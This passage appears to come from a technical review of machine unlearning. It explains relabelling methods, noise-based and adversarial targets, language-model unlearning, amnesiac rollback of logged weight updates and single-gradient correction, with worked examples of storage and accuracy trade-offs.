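where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. After deleting a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, Fan and colleagues averaged the difference from a retrained network over four measures. It was 7.15 percentage points for plain relabelling and 1.15 for SalUn. Nearly all of the improvement came from one measure, a membership inference score. The error rate on the deleted images was 5.2% after retraining, 7.6% after plain relabelling and 2.9% after SalUn, so on that measure SalUn was no closer. It had only exchanged too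 much forgetting for too little.

It's unclear whether choosing the right weights helps. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. They kept everything else the same, including the loss, the learning rate and the number of epochs. They deleted each CIFAR-10 category in turn from a ResNet-18, with three random seeds. In all three conditions, accuracy on the deleted category fell to 0%.

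Habbati and colleagues then tested whether the deleted category was still recognisable from the network's features, the list of numbers that the layer before the output produces for each image. They averaged the features of five images from the category and counted how many of its other images lay closest to this average. An untrained network provides a baseline, since some images resemble one another even without any learning.

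| Network | Deleted-category images recovered |
|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the category | 41.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% |

The three unlearned networks no longer predicted the category, but they still grouped its images almost as a trained network would. The row without a mask reports ordinary relabelling with retain data, so the result is evidence against relabelling in general. The five images can't explain the result, because the retrained network was given them too.

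Habbati and colleagues attribute the similarity between the masks to the concentration of gradients in the late layers. Before masking, these layers had about 99% of the squared gradient from random labels, so all three conditions changed much the same part of the network. SalUn's masks for different categories also overlapped with each other about as much as with a mask computed from the retain set.

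These experiments tested only class deletion on one architecture. On CIFAR-100, the recovery rates were 25.5% to 27.4% after unlearning and 25.5% after retraining, so the test found no leftover information. The mask may matter more for image generators. When Fan and colleagues removed airplanes from one, a random mask sometimes produced noise and degraded other objects, while SalUn's mask did not.

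### Changing the input instead of the label

All the methods so far need the sensitive data for further training. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, assume that the owner must delete the data at once. Their method, UNSIR, makes a substitute for the deleted category $y$ out of noise. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts a random image $N$ to raise the network's loss on that category:

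$$\min_N \; -L(N, y; w_0) + \lambda \lVert N \rVert$$

The second term keeps the pixel values from growing too large. The owner labels the finished noise with the deleted category, mixes it with a sample of the retain set and trains for one epoch at a high learning rate. Tarun and colleagues call this the impair step. The owner then does one epoch of repair training on the retained sample.

The label here is the category's real one, and the input is false. A linear classifier shows why this can cause forgetting. One step on the noise changes the deleted category's logit for another input $x_q$ by

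$$\eta\,(1 - p_y)\,N^\top x_q$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the category on the noise. The search has driven $p_y$ close to zero, so the step is almost as large as it can be. The search has also pushed $N$ away from whatever the network associates with the category. For typical images of that category, $N^\top x_q$ is therefore negative and the logit falls. Deep networks are not linear, but Tarun and colleagues give a similar intuition when they describe the noise as "anti-samples".

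UNSIR can delete only entire classes, because its noise represents a whole class and can't be used to target one person's photographs within a class that remains.

Adversarial Machine Unlearning (AMUN), which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny also describes, works on individual examples. For each image to be forgotten, the owner finds a slightly altered copy that the network misclassifies, and trains the network on that copy with the wrong label. The network already predicts this label for the copy, so training changes the network less than in Boundary Shrink, which attaches the wrong label to the original image. The boundary between the two categories moves slightly, which lowers the network's confidence on the original.

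This allows unlearning without the retain set. *AMUN* (2025) reports a test that used only the forget set, which was a random tenth of the training data. Afterwards the network correctly classified 94.3% of the deleted images, 97.5% of the retained ones and 91.7% of the test images. The method can still overshoot. When Mirlach and colleagues used it to delete 1% of their CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on these fell to 87.9%, compared with 94.2% after retraining. For a 10% deletion, the two accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

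In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's analysis, success depends on two conditions. The network's output should change slowly as its input changes, and a retrained network should misclassify the same altered images. The second matters because training on the wrong label moves the weights away from the goal if the retrained network would classify the altered image correctly.

### Targets from comparable unseen data

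None of these targets is a direct estimate of how a network treats ordinary images it hasn't seen. Mirlach and colleagues get such an estimate from held-out data. For each batch $B_f$ of forgotten images, their method, ReGUn, draws a batch $B_h$ of unseen images with the same number from each category and averages the original network's predictions on them:

$$q(B_f) = \frac{1}{|B_h|} \sum_{x \in B_h} p_{w_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

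Training then pulls the forgotten images towards that average and keeps the ordinary loss on a batch $B_r$ of retained ones:

$$L = \lambda_f \frac{1}{|B_f|} \sum_{x \in B_f} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(B_f)\,\|\,p_w(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \lambda_r \frac{1}{|B_r|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_r} -\log p_w(y \mid x)$$

The original network has learned from the forget set, but the method queries it only on other images, which should dilute that influence.

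This appears to supply the stopping point that random labels lack. If a batch contains only couches, and the network gives "couch" an average probability of 60% on unseen couches, the target is 60%. But the published algorithm uses one average for the whole batch, which causes trouble when the batch is mixed. If the batch and its held-out counterpart each contain ten images from each of CIFAR-10's ten categories, and the network classifies most of the held-out images correctly, the average is close to 10% for every category. Each forgotten image then gets an almost uniform target, much like random labels drawn from all ten categories. Mirlach and colleagues chose a batch average to avoid noisy matches between individual images, but a separate average for each category would avoid those too.

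Their experiments deleted images at random, so most batches were presumably mixed. After a 10% deletion, the network still classified 96.7% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 94.3% after retraining. Its test accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 93.8% after retraining. Since the target was nearly uniform, the high accuracy on the deleted images probably resulted largely from the retained data and the limited training. The owner also needs labelled images that the network never trained on. The experiments reserved 10% of the available training data for this.

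### Next tokens as labels

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of categories. Its training loss on a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the cross-entropy summed over positions:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

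In a language model, the label at each position is the next token. Relabelling with random tokens would train the model to write gibberish, so developers replace the text with other fluent text.

In an early example, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a language model. They replaced distinctive expressions in the books with generic ones and used the model's own predictions to create new next-token labels for training. Before this training, the model completed a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Afterwards, it named "a talking cat and a dragon". It also continued a sentence about Ron and Hermione with a trip to the park to play basketball, and described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director".

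Generic text thus trains the model to continue as if the names had no special meaning. This is close to the aim of unlearning, since a model that had not been trained on the books would also guess. But some of the guesses are false and stated confidently, and if the text were about a private individual instead of a fictional wizard, they would be false statements about a real person.

A second option is to pair each sensitive question with "I don't know". This teaches the model to decline, which looks honest and is easy to check. But it is the right target only if a model retrained without the sensitive data would also decline, and many models would guess instead. Also, if every training question about a group of people has this same answer, the model can fit the data by declining all questions of that kind, including questions about people who never asked for deletion. To prevent this, the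 training data must also include ordinary answers about those other people.

In language models, the closest counterpart to random labels is mismatched answers. The developer pairs a question about one person's birthplace with another person's birthplace, so the model learns a specific false fact in the right style. As with images, training on several different wrong answers would spread the model's probability among them, which is usually closer to what a model that never saw the fact would guess.

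*UNDIAL* (2024) keeps the original text and changes the probabilities. The method takes the original model's logits at each position and subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token to be forgotten:

$$z^{\text{adjusted}} = z^{\text{original}} - \gamma\, e_{x_t}$$

where $e_{x_t}$ has a 1 at the token $x_t$ and zeros elsewhere. The softmax of these logits becomes the target, and the model trains to match it. This is self-distillation, because the target comes from the model's own earlier predictions.

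Subtracting $\gamma$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^{-\gamma}$. A token with a 99% probability falls to 40% when $\gamma$ is 5, and to about 0.5% when $\gamma$ is 10. The other tokens' probabilities keep the same ratios to one another, so the model learns to output what was already its next-best continuation. The gradient falls to zero once the model matches the target, and *UNDIAL* attributes the method's stability over long training to this.

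This endpoint is well defined but may be wrong. If any competent model would predict an ordinary word with 90% probability, the same subtraction with $\gamma$ at 10 would reduce that probability to about 0.04%. A retrained model would still predict the word, so the owner must either adjust only selected tokens or accept damage to common phrases. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related failure in methods that penalise a whole text without singling out the relevant tokens. When the unlearning was too strong, the model ignored every token in the prompt and produced meaningless output, such as a row of dots.

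### Recovering the original answer

A replacement answer can hide the original without removing it. The probability that a model gives the original answer $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $s$ is a product:

$$P(a \mid s) = p(a_1 \mid s) \prod_{t=2}^{n} p(a_t \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Training on "I don't know" raises the probability of "I" as the first token and so lowers $p(a_1 \mid s)$. The original answer never appears in the new training text, so the loss does not directly lower the later factors. If the first factor falls from 0.9 to 0.001 while the product of the others stays at 0.8, the chance of getting the full answer drops from 72% to 0.08%. But someone who supplies the first token of the answer would still get the rest 80% of the time. In practice, the later factors would also change somewhat because all the factors share weights.

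UNDIAL is less exposed to this trick because it trains on the original text and makes each forgotten token less likely after the tokens that precede it in that text. But it still trains on particular wordings, and a question in another language reaches the same fact through a different sequence of tokens.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) tried that after an apparently successful removal of Harry Potter. Asked in Russian who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a fictional character and named Rowling's novels. Russian questions about other characters also produced facts from the books, and adding a short string of odd words to the prompt produced one of Dumbledore's lines. These examples come without a success rate, but even a few show that the removal was incomplete. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to Eldan and Russinovich, also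 concludes that removing Harry Potter is harder than they reported.

The 2025 work on the dilemma of unlearning offers a possible explanation. It found that unlearning disrupts the model's focus on the prompt's tokens. If the familiar wording no longer retrieves the answer but the answer is still stored, a different wording might still retrieve it.

Another way to test the same possibility is to train the model again. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used unlearning to make a language model simulate a beginner, for example at handling programming errors. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of unlearned material rose from 10% to 50%. The model then relearned, either from fixed material or in a dialogue with a second language model acting as a coach. Both methods improved performance at every level of unlearning, and coaching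 gave the better balance between missed and mistaken answers.

Such recovery is weak evidence that the original knowledge survived, because a model never trained on the material would also improve when taught it. The test needs a comparison model, retrained without the forgotten data and then taught the same material. If the unlearned model recovers faster or more fully than this one improves, that suggests some of the original knowledge remained. Habbati and colleagues' image experiment includes this control, and the results were 93% against 41.5%. For a large language model, the control requires repeating the expensive original training without the forgotten text.

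## Recording updates and subtracting them: the amnesiac method

Relabelling and the methods derived from it start from a finished network, but the owner has to set up amnesiac rollback before training because it requires saving every change to the weights as it happens. The owner can then delete the sensitive records as soon as a request arrives, since undoing their updates requires only the saved changes and a list of which batches contained which records.

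### The algorithm

During training, the owner keeps an index of which examples were in which batch, and a log with one entry per batch. The entry for step $t$ is the change that the batch made to the weights, $\Delta_t = w_{t+1} - w_t$. It contains as many numbers as the network has weights. After $T$ steps, the final weights equal the starting weights plus all the entries:

$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta_t$$

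When someone asks for the removal of a forget set $D_f$, the owner finds every batch that held at least one of its examples and subtracts the corresponding entries:

$$w' = w_T - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}[\,b_t \cap D_f \neq \emptyset\,]\,\Delta_t$$

The indicator is 1 if batch $b_t$ shares an example with the forget set and 0 otherwise. The result is the starting weights plus the updates from batches that contain no forget-set examples. Removing an image that appeared once in each of ten epochs requires ten subtractions, which take seconds. If accuracy drops, the owner follows up with repair training.

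*Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) observes that handling several requests one by one gives the same weights as handling them together. This holds only if the owner deletes each subtracted update from the log. Otherwise, if a batch contains examples from two requests, the owner would subtract its update twice. It also assumes no repair training between requests. Repair training makes new updates from retained examples, and someone may later withdraw one of those examples, so the owner has to log the repair steps too.

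### Updates that came after the removed one

Rollback produces a different network from the one that training without the forgotten examples would have produced. Graves and colleagues explain why with a network trained on three batches, $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. If the owner undoes the update from $b_1$, the update from $b_2$ stays in the weights, but SGD computed it after $b_1$ had changed them. Training on $b_0$ and $b_2$ alone would have given a different update from $b_2$.

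Let $g_2(w)$ be the gradient on $b_2$ at weights $w$, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights after $b_0$ and after $b_1$. Rollback ends at $w_1 - \eta\, g_2(w_2)$ and retraining at $w_1 - \eta\, g_2(w_1)$, so rollback misses by

$$\eta\,\big[g_2(w_1) - g_2(w_2)\big]$$

A network with a single weight shows how large this can be. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each batch moves it halfway to a target: 2 for $b_0$, 10 for $b_1$ and 4 for $b_2$. The weight goes from 0 to 1, then to 5.5, then back to 4.75. Subtracting the 4.5 that $b_1$ added leaves 0.25, whereas training on $b_0$ and $b_2$ alone would have gone from 0 to 1 to 2.5. The last batch lowered the weight by 0.75 because $b_1$ had carried it past 4. Rollback keeps that decrease, even though $b_2$ would have raised the weight if $b_1$ had never been used.

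In this example, the uncorrected weight is 2.25 above the retrained one and the rolled-back weight is 2.25 below it, so rollback doesn't reduce the error. After one more batch of the same kind, rollback would increase the error from about 1.1 to about 3.4. This happens because rollback subtracts the whole update, even though later training has already undone part of it.

Real training steps are far smaller than half the distance to a target, but thousands of them may follow the removed update. Their effect depends on how the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, the removed update barely changes later steps, so subtracting it is about right. Where the loss curves downwards, later steps can amplify the update, so subtraction removes too little. The Taylor expansion behind single-gradient correction describes this dependence in general.

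### The rest of the batch

Each logged update also includes gradients from examples that nobody asked to remove. With plain SGD and batches of 64, an update is the average of 64 gradients multiplied by the learning rate. Removing one image after ten epochs of training therefore means subtracting ten updates, which contain 640 gradients, 630 of them from retained images.

How much this matters depends on how the owner forms the batches. If the owner reshuffles the data every epoch, subtracting the updates affects up to 630 different images, most of which lose one of their ten contributions. If the batches stay the same, the same 63 images lose all ten, so the network forgets them about as thoroughly as the image being removed.

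With $N$ training images and batches of $B$, the expected share of batches that contain at least one of $k$ scattered images is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{B}{N}\right)^k$$

If 50,000 images are split into batches of 64, eight scattered images affect about 1% of the batches in an epoch, and 100 affect about 12%. These figures are illustrative because Graves and colleagues do not state their batch size.

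In their own experiments, test accuracy averaged over ten runs stayed close to its original level with up to 1% of the batches removed, then fell quickly beyond that. At 64 images per batch, this limit allows about eight scattered images to be deleted. Deletions add up, so the limit applies to all requests over the life of the model, unless repair training restores the accuracy in between. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, Graves and colleagues removed about 6% of the batches, which would correspond to roughly 48 scattered images in batches of 64. Accuracy on the other data dropped at first, but a small amount of repair training restored it.

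Deleting a whole class exceeds any such allowance. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the training data, so the chance that a random batch of 128 contains none of its images is about one in 700,000. Rollback would then subtract every entry in the log and return the network to its random starting weights, so repair training would amount to retraining from scratch. Graves and colleagues found that deleting a full MNIST class affected almost every batch, so they cut the class to 100 training examples for their accuracy test.

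Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, applied rollback to whole classes without repair training. After they deleted one CIFAR-10 category from a ResNet18, accuracy on the other nine was 13.6%, compared with 73.6% after retraining, and it was zero on two of the three retained categories they list separately. Their MNIST networks kept 60% to 75% accuracy on the retained digits, much more than an untrained network could achieve, so Gogineni and Nadimi presumably stopped subtracting updates once the deleted digit was gone. Even then, one of these networks recognised only 0.4% of the 7s after the 3s were deleted. In further tests, accuracy on the retained data fell as the share of affected batches rose from 2% to 10%, as Graves and colleagues had also found.

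### Momentum, Adam and other stored state

So far, each log entry has come from the gradient of a single batch. Many training runs instead use momentum, which moves the weights along a running total of past gradients:

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + \nabla L(w_t; b_t), \qquad \Delta_t = -\eta\, v_t$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, give their half-life as $\log 0.5 / \log \beta$ steps, which is about 6.6 steps for the common value of 0.9. Writing out the total shows what an entry contains:

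$$\Delta_t = -\eta\,\big[\nabla L(w_t; b_t) + \beta\, \nabla L(w_{t-1}; b_{t-1}) + \beta^2\, \nabla L(w_{t-2}; b_{t-2}) + \dots\big]$$

With $\beta$ at 0.9, the coefficients 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, and the batch's own gradient accounts for only 1 of the 10. Subtracting the entry removes that part along with the fading gradients of earlier batches, which mostly held retained data. But the forgotten batch's gradient also entered the following steps, with coefficients that add up to 9, and rollback subtracts those steps only if their batches also contained a forgotten example. Except near the end of training, rollback therefore undoes only about a tenth of the batch's direct effect on the weights. An owner could store the raw gradients instead and subtract ten times as much, but this would still ignore how later gradients depended on earlier weights.

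Adam, another common optimiser, is harder to reverse. It keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, and divides each weight's step by the square root of the second average. The usual decay constant for the squares is 0.999, so a gradient's contribution to that average halves about every 693 steps, which is most of a 782-batch epoch in the CIFAR example. A forgotten image therefore alters the size of many later steps, and subtracting a fixed multiple of its own log entry can't undo this. Graves and colleagues don't say which optimiser they used, so it is unclear how much these errors affect their results.

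The running averages also matter after the subtraction. X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that two networks with equal weights but different Adam averages can learn differently. If the owner starts repair training with the old averages, the first steps still include gradients from the forgotten data. Resetting the averages first avoids this.

ResNet18's batch normalisation layers also store running means and variances of the values that pass through them, which the network uses when it makes predictions. Training updates these statistics directly from the data, not through the gradient. If the log covers only the trained weights, rollback leaves the statistics unchanged. They still reflect the forgotten images and no longer match the rolled-back weights. According to Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, recomputing these statistics after a change in weights measurably shifts performance. The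 mismatch could therefore explain part of the accuracy loss after rollback and part of the quick recovery in repair training. The owner can recompute the statistics by running the retain set through the network once, without gradient steps.

### The size of the log

Storing one update of ResNet18's 11.2 million weights takes about 45 MB at four bytes per weight. Training on 50,000 images in batches of 64 requires 782 updates per epoch, or 7,820 in ten epochs, so a complete log takes about 350 GB. This figure is also an illustration, since the original experiments may have used a different batch size.

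Graves and colleagues acknowledge the storage cost but argue that mass storage is so cheap that the log usually costs less than retraining a full model. The argument is weak for a network of this size. Foster and colleagues retrained a ResNet18 in half an hour at most, so the log would save little computing per request. The savings could add up over many requests, but the network needs repair training after only a few.

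The log of updates is hard to store for large language models because its size grows with the number of training steps times the number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, storing one update takes 28 GB, and storing 100,000 would take 2.8 petabytes. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call such a log prohibitive and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has implemented rollback for a large language model. They add that developers can't use the method unless they set up the log before training. Their own method uses a few saved copies of the whole model, which developers usually keep anyway.

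Larger batches shrink the log because they mean fewer updates. But they also mean that each forgotten image takes more retained ones with it. For the CIFAR example:

| Batch size | Log for ten epochs | Batches affected by 8 images | Batches affected by 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 TB | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 350 GB | 1.0% | 12% |
| 128 | 175 GB | 2.0% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 22 GB | 15% | 87% |

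For small deletions, doubling the batch size halves the log and doubles the share of affected batches. Gogineni and Nadimi report that rollback reduces accuracy on retained data more when batches are larger. Only batches of one image avoid the collateral loss completely, but their log is 64 times as large as the log for batches of 64.

### Ways to shrink it

An owner who expects requests about only some of the data can log just the batches that contain those data, as Graves and colleagues suggest. If 500 of the 50,000 images are likely to be the subject of requests and they are scattered at random, about 47% of the batches contain at least one, so the log for ten epochs still takes about 165 GB. If the owner groups these images into the same batches, they fill only eight batches per epoch, the log takes about 3.6 GB, and deleting all 500 images removes only 1% of the updates.

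*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of grouping. It suggests that wealthier or more educated people may be more likely to ask for removal, so an owner could use such traits to predict requests. But people outside the predicted group also have the right to erasure, and the log has no entries to subtract for them. Grouping also makes the batches less varied, which can change what the network learns.

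Zhang, Pan and colleagues also store one total per batch, summed over all epochs, instead of a separate entry for each epoch. In the CIFAR example, this reduces the log from 350 GB to 35 GB. Each batch must contain the same images in every epoch, so subtracting an affected batch's total also removes everything the other 63 images contributed.

Another option is to discard older entries. *Machine Unlearning with Minimal Gradient Dependence for High Unlearning Ratios* (2024) uses gradient information from only the last few epochs, but computes a correction from it instead of subtracting updates. In plain rollback, keeping the last two of ten epochs would cut the log to 70 GB but leave the forgotten image's first eight updates in the weights.

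Gogineni and Nadimi keep every log entry but store only part of each. Before saving an update, they set a share of it to zero in each layer, as much as 90% in the early layers and 40% to 50% in the last ones. The early layers detect general features that all categories use, so leaving most of their updates in place preserves accuracy on the retained data. The logs were 75% smaller on average. In the CIFAR-10 test where plain rollback left 13.6% accuracy on the retained categories, this version left 73.7% without repair training, about the same as retraining.

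This is a large improvement in accuracy, but it is less clear how much the method removes. The part of each update that the owner doesn't store stays in the network, including whatever the forgotten images contributed to it. Gogineni and Nadimi pruned as much as they could while keeping accuracy on the deleted class at zero, but a network can fail to identify a class and still hold a good deal of information about it, as Habbati and colleagues found with relabelling. The improvement may come partly from removing less, since pruning at random preserved accuracy better than discarding the smallest numbers, probably because discarding the smallest keeps the largest changes in the log and so subtracts more from the network.

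Federated learning avoids the problem of mixed batches in a different way. There, many participants train on their own data and send their updates to a central server, which averages them. If participant $u$ has a share $p_u$ of the data, the server can separate that participant's update $\Delta U$ from the overall update $\Delta M$:

$$\Delta M^{u} = \frac{1}{1-p_u}\,\big(\Delta M - p_u\, \Delta U\big)$$

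The result is the average update of the other participants. *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025) compares this average with the departing participant's update for each weight and rolls back only the weights where the departing participant's update was much larger. This preserves the other participants' contributions to the remaining weights. But they computed their later updates from a shared model that the departing participant had already influenced, so the order problem remains.

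Methods that replay training instead of subtracting recorded updates keep the smallest logs. X's system stores a 32-byte record for each small batch, plus a list of the examples in it. For the 7,820 batches of the CIFAR example, the records would take about 250 KB.

### Personal data in the log

A log of updates can contain the data the owner is supposed to delete. In a linear classifier, one SGD step on a single record changes each row of the weight matrix by a multiple of that record, so anyone who reads the log can recover the record up to scale. Larger batches and deeper networks mix the records, which makes recovery harder but still possible.

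The owner therefore has to delete the subtracted entries as well. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that the method no longer needs them after the subtraction. If the owner kept them, adding them back to the corrected weights would restore the original network, apart from rounding errors.

Deleting those entries does not remove every trace of the forgotten record from the log. SGD computed the later entries at weights that the record had influenced, and with momentum they also contain fading multiples of the record's gradient. The owner can't delete all the later entries without losing the ability to handle future requests.

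The index can also be a privacy risk. In X's system, the training plan can keep an example's identifier after its content is deleted. If the identifier can be linked to a person, an entry placing it in a particular batch shows that the person's data helped train the network. Anyone who can read the owner's files would then have direct evidence of this, without the uncertainty of a membership inference attack.

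## Unrolling SGD into a single-gradient correction

Rollback needs a log because each update depends on the weights at that moment, and the finished network doesn't store those earlier weights. Thudi and colleagues avoid the log by approximating every update from the weights at the start of training. Their approximation divides an example's effect on the final weights into two parts. A single gradient can undo one part, but undoing the other would take at least as much computation as retraining the network.

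### Two steps of training

To unroll SGD is to write the final weights as the starting weights plus every update. With two batches, $b_0$ and $b_1$, this gives

$$w_2 = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla L(w_0; b_0) - \eta\,\nabla L(w_1; b_1)$$

The gradient on $b_1$ is the difficult part, because it depends on $w_1$, which $b_0$ has already changed. A Taylor expansion estimates a function near some point from its value and derivatives at that point. For the gradient on $b_1$, the estimate is

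$$\nabla L(w_1; b_1) \approx \nabla L(w_0; b_1) + H_1\,(w_1 - w_0)$$

where $H_1$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss on $b_1$ at the initial weights. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first step moved them by $-\eta\,\nabla L(w_0; b_0)$, so

$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,\big[\nabla L(w_0; b_0) + \nabla L(w_0; b_1)\big] + \eta^2 H_1 \nabla L(w_0; b_0)$$

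The right-hand side now depends only on the initial weights and the two batches. The Hessian term is the effect of $b_0$ on the update from $b_1$. Rollback leaves this kind of effect in place.

### The general formula

Let $g_i$ be the gradient on batch $b_i$ at the initial weights, and $H_i$ the Hessian there. Repeating the substitution for $t$ steps gives

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

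$$f(i) = -\eta\, H_i \left(-\eta \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} f(j)\right), \qquad f(0) = 0$$

The expression in the large brackets is an estimate of how far the weights have moved before step $i$. Multiplying it by $H_i$ gives the resulting change in the gradient, and multiplying by $-\eta$ gives the change in the update. The definition is recursive because the movement includes the changes in earlier updates.

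The gradient sum, $-\eta \sum g_i$, does not depend on the order of the batches, because every gradient is evaluated at the same weights. The curvature sum, $\sum f(i)$, does depend on the order, because each Hessian multiplies only the gradients of earlier batches. With two batches, the curvature sum is $\eta^2 H_1 g_0$, and swapping them changes it to $\eta^2 H_0 g_1$.

The one-weight network from the rollback example illustrates both sums. Moving the weight halfway to each target (2, then 10, then 4) is SGD with a learning rate of 0.5 and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - \text{target})^2$. At the starting weight of 0, the gradients are $-2$, $-10$ and $-4$, and the second derivative is always 1. The gradient sum contributes $0.5 \times 16 = 8$. The curvature terms are $f(1) = -0.5$ and $f(2) = -2.75$, which bring the weight to 4.75, the same value as before. The expansion is exact here only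 because the loss is quadratic. If the batch with target 10 had come first, the gradient sum would still contribute 8, but the curvature sum would be $-4.25$ and the weight would end at 3.75.

### Adding back one gradient

Suppose the forgotten example $x^*$ appears once in each of $m$ epochs, in batches of $b$ examples. SGD averages the gradients in a batch, so each appearance adds $1/b$ of the example's gradient to the gradient sum. At the initial weights that gradient is the same every time, so the sum contains $m$ identical copies of it. Adding them back gives the single-gradient correction:

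$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta m}{b}\,\nabla L(w_0; x^*)$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, ten epochs and batches of 64, the multiplier is about 0.0016.

To apply the correction, the owner loads the initial weights, computes the gradient on the example with its true label, scales that gradient and adds it to the final weights. The method needs the example, the three training settings and the initial weights, but no update log or retained data. An owner who kept neither the initial weights nor the random seed that generated them can't use it. For a ResNet18, the initial weights fit in one 45 MB file.

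Thudi and colleagues estimate that the correction takes as much compute as one training step, and a run typically has about 100,000 steps. They calculate that SISA, the exact method that retrains only an affected sub-model, would need at least about 157 sub-models, or that many saved stages of training in each, to use less compute. Bourtoule and colleagues originally tested far fewer.

Forgetting several examples requires one gradient per example. These gradients are all computed at the initial weights, so the owner can process requests in any order, one at a time or together, and get the same result. The correction subtracts only the forgotten example's share of each batch update, whereas rollback discards the whole update.

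The correction ignores the curvature sum, so how close it comes to retraining depends on that sum. In the one-weight network, forgetting the batch with target 10 means adding $0.5 \times (-10)$ to 4.75, which gives $-0.25$. Retraining without that batch gives 2.5. The correction therefore increased the error slightly, from 2.25 to 2.75. The forgotten batch had contributed 5 to the gradient sum, but also $-2.75$ to the curvature sum.

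The correction is more accurate when the steps are smaller. With a learning rate of 0.05, training on the same three batches gives a weight of about 0.77, and retraining gives about 0.30. The correction gives about 0.27, which reduces the error from 0.47 to 0.03. The gradient sum shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, and the curvature sum shrinks roughly in proportion to its square. One gradient therefore accounts for most of the example's effect when the steps are small and few.

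### Why not remove the rest

An obvious improvement would be to subtract the example's part of the curvature sum as well. Thudi and colleagues estimate the cost by counting terms. They keep only the part of the sum that contains $\eta^2$:

$$\eta^2 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j$$

Suppose the example appears only in the batch at step $i^*$. The Hessian of that batch multiplies each of the $i^*$ earlier gradients, giving $i^*$ terms that describe how earlier training affected the example's own update. Each of the $t-1-i^*$ later steps has one term containing the gradient $g_{i^*}$, and these terms describe how the example affected later updates. The total is $t-1$ terms, whatever the value of $i^*$. In a run of five steps, numbered 0 to 4, an example in step 2 affects $H_2 g_0$, $H_2 g_1$, $H_3 g_2$ and $H_4 g_2$. In real training, more terms are affected because the example comes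 back every epoch.

Each term is a Hessian-vector product $Hv$, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$. Software can compute it in time proportional to the number of weights without building the Hessian, which for ResNet18 would have more than $10^{14}$ entries. Each product still takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With batches of one, computing $t-1$ of them takes about as much computation as the $t$ steps of training.

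For larger batches, Thudi and colleagues divide this amount of computation by $b$, reasoning that only one example in the batch matters. That reduction looks too large, because computing a term like $H_4 g_2$ requires only the forgotten example's share of $g_2$ but the Hessian of all of batch 4.

However, the owner doesn't have to compute the terms one by one. All the Hessians use the initial weights, so the owner can compute the terms that multiply the forgotten example's gradient in one weighted pass over the training data, however many epochs the run had. Another pass would compute the earlier gradients that the example's own Hessian multiplies. For a long run, this takes much less compute than retraining, but still far more than computing one gradient. The owner also needs the retain set and the batch order.

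Even then, the terms with $\eta^3$ and higher powers remain. They contain products of Hessians from different steps, which don't combine as easily. To remove the example from the whole curvature sum, the owner would have to run the recursion for $f(i)$ through the entire training history, with at least one Hessian-vector product per step. This is why Thudi and colleagues correct only the gradient sum. They use the size of the $\eta^2$ part to define unlearning error, their estimate of what the correction misses.

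They concentrate on $\eta^2$ because learning rates are usually well below 1, which makes higher powers smaller. But higher powers also have more terms, about $t^2/2$ for $\eta^2$ and $t^3/6$ for $\eta^3$. If the terms all point the same way and $\sigma$ is the typical curvature, the $\eta^3$ part is $\eta\sigma t/3$ times as large as the $\eta^2$ part. Five epochs of their CIFAR-10 training take 7,812 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, both chosen for illustration, that ratio is 26. In practice many terms cancel, but a small learning rate doesn't justify stopping at $\eta^2$ unless the run is also short or the loss is nearly flat.

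### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes plain SGD with a constant learning rate, on data that are the same in every epoch. Thudi and colleagues removed several common features from their training code to match these conditions. The public implementation they started from reaches 93% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, and their simplified version reached about 77%. They note that training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model, often imposes similar restrictions.

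Some of these restrictions look easier to relax than others:

- If the learning rate varies, the multiplier $\eta m$ becomes the sum of the learning rates at the steps where the example appeared. The owner needs the schedule and the batch order.
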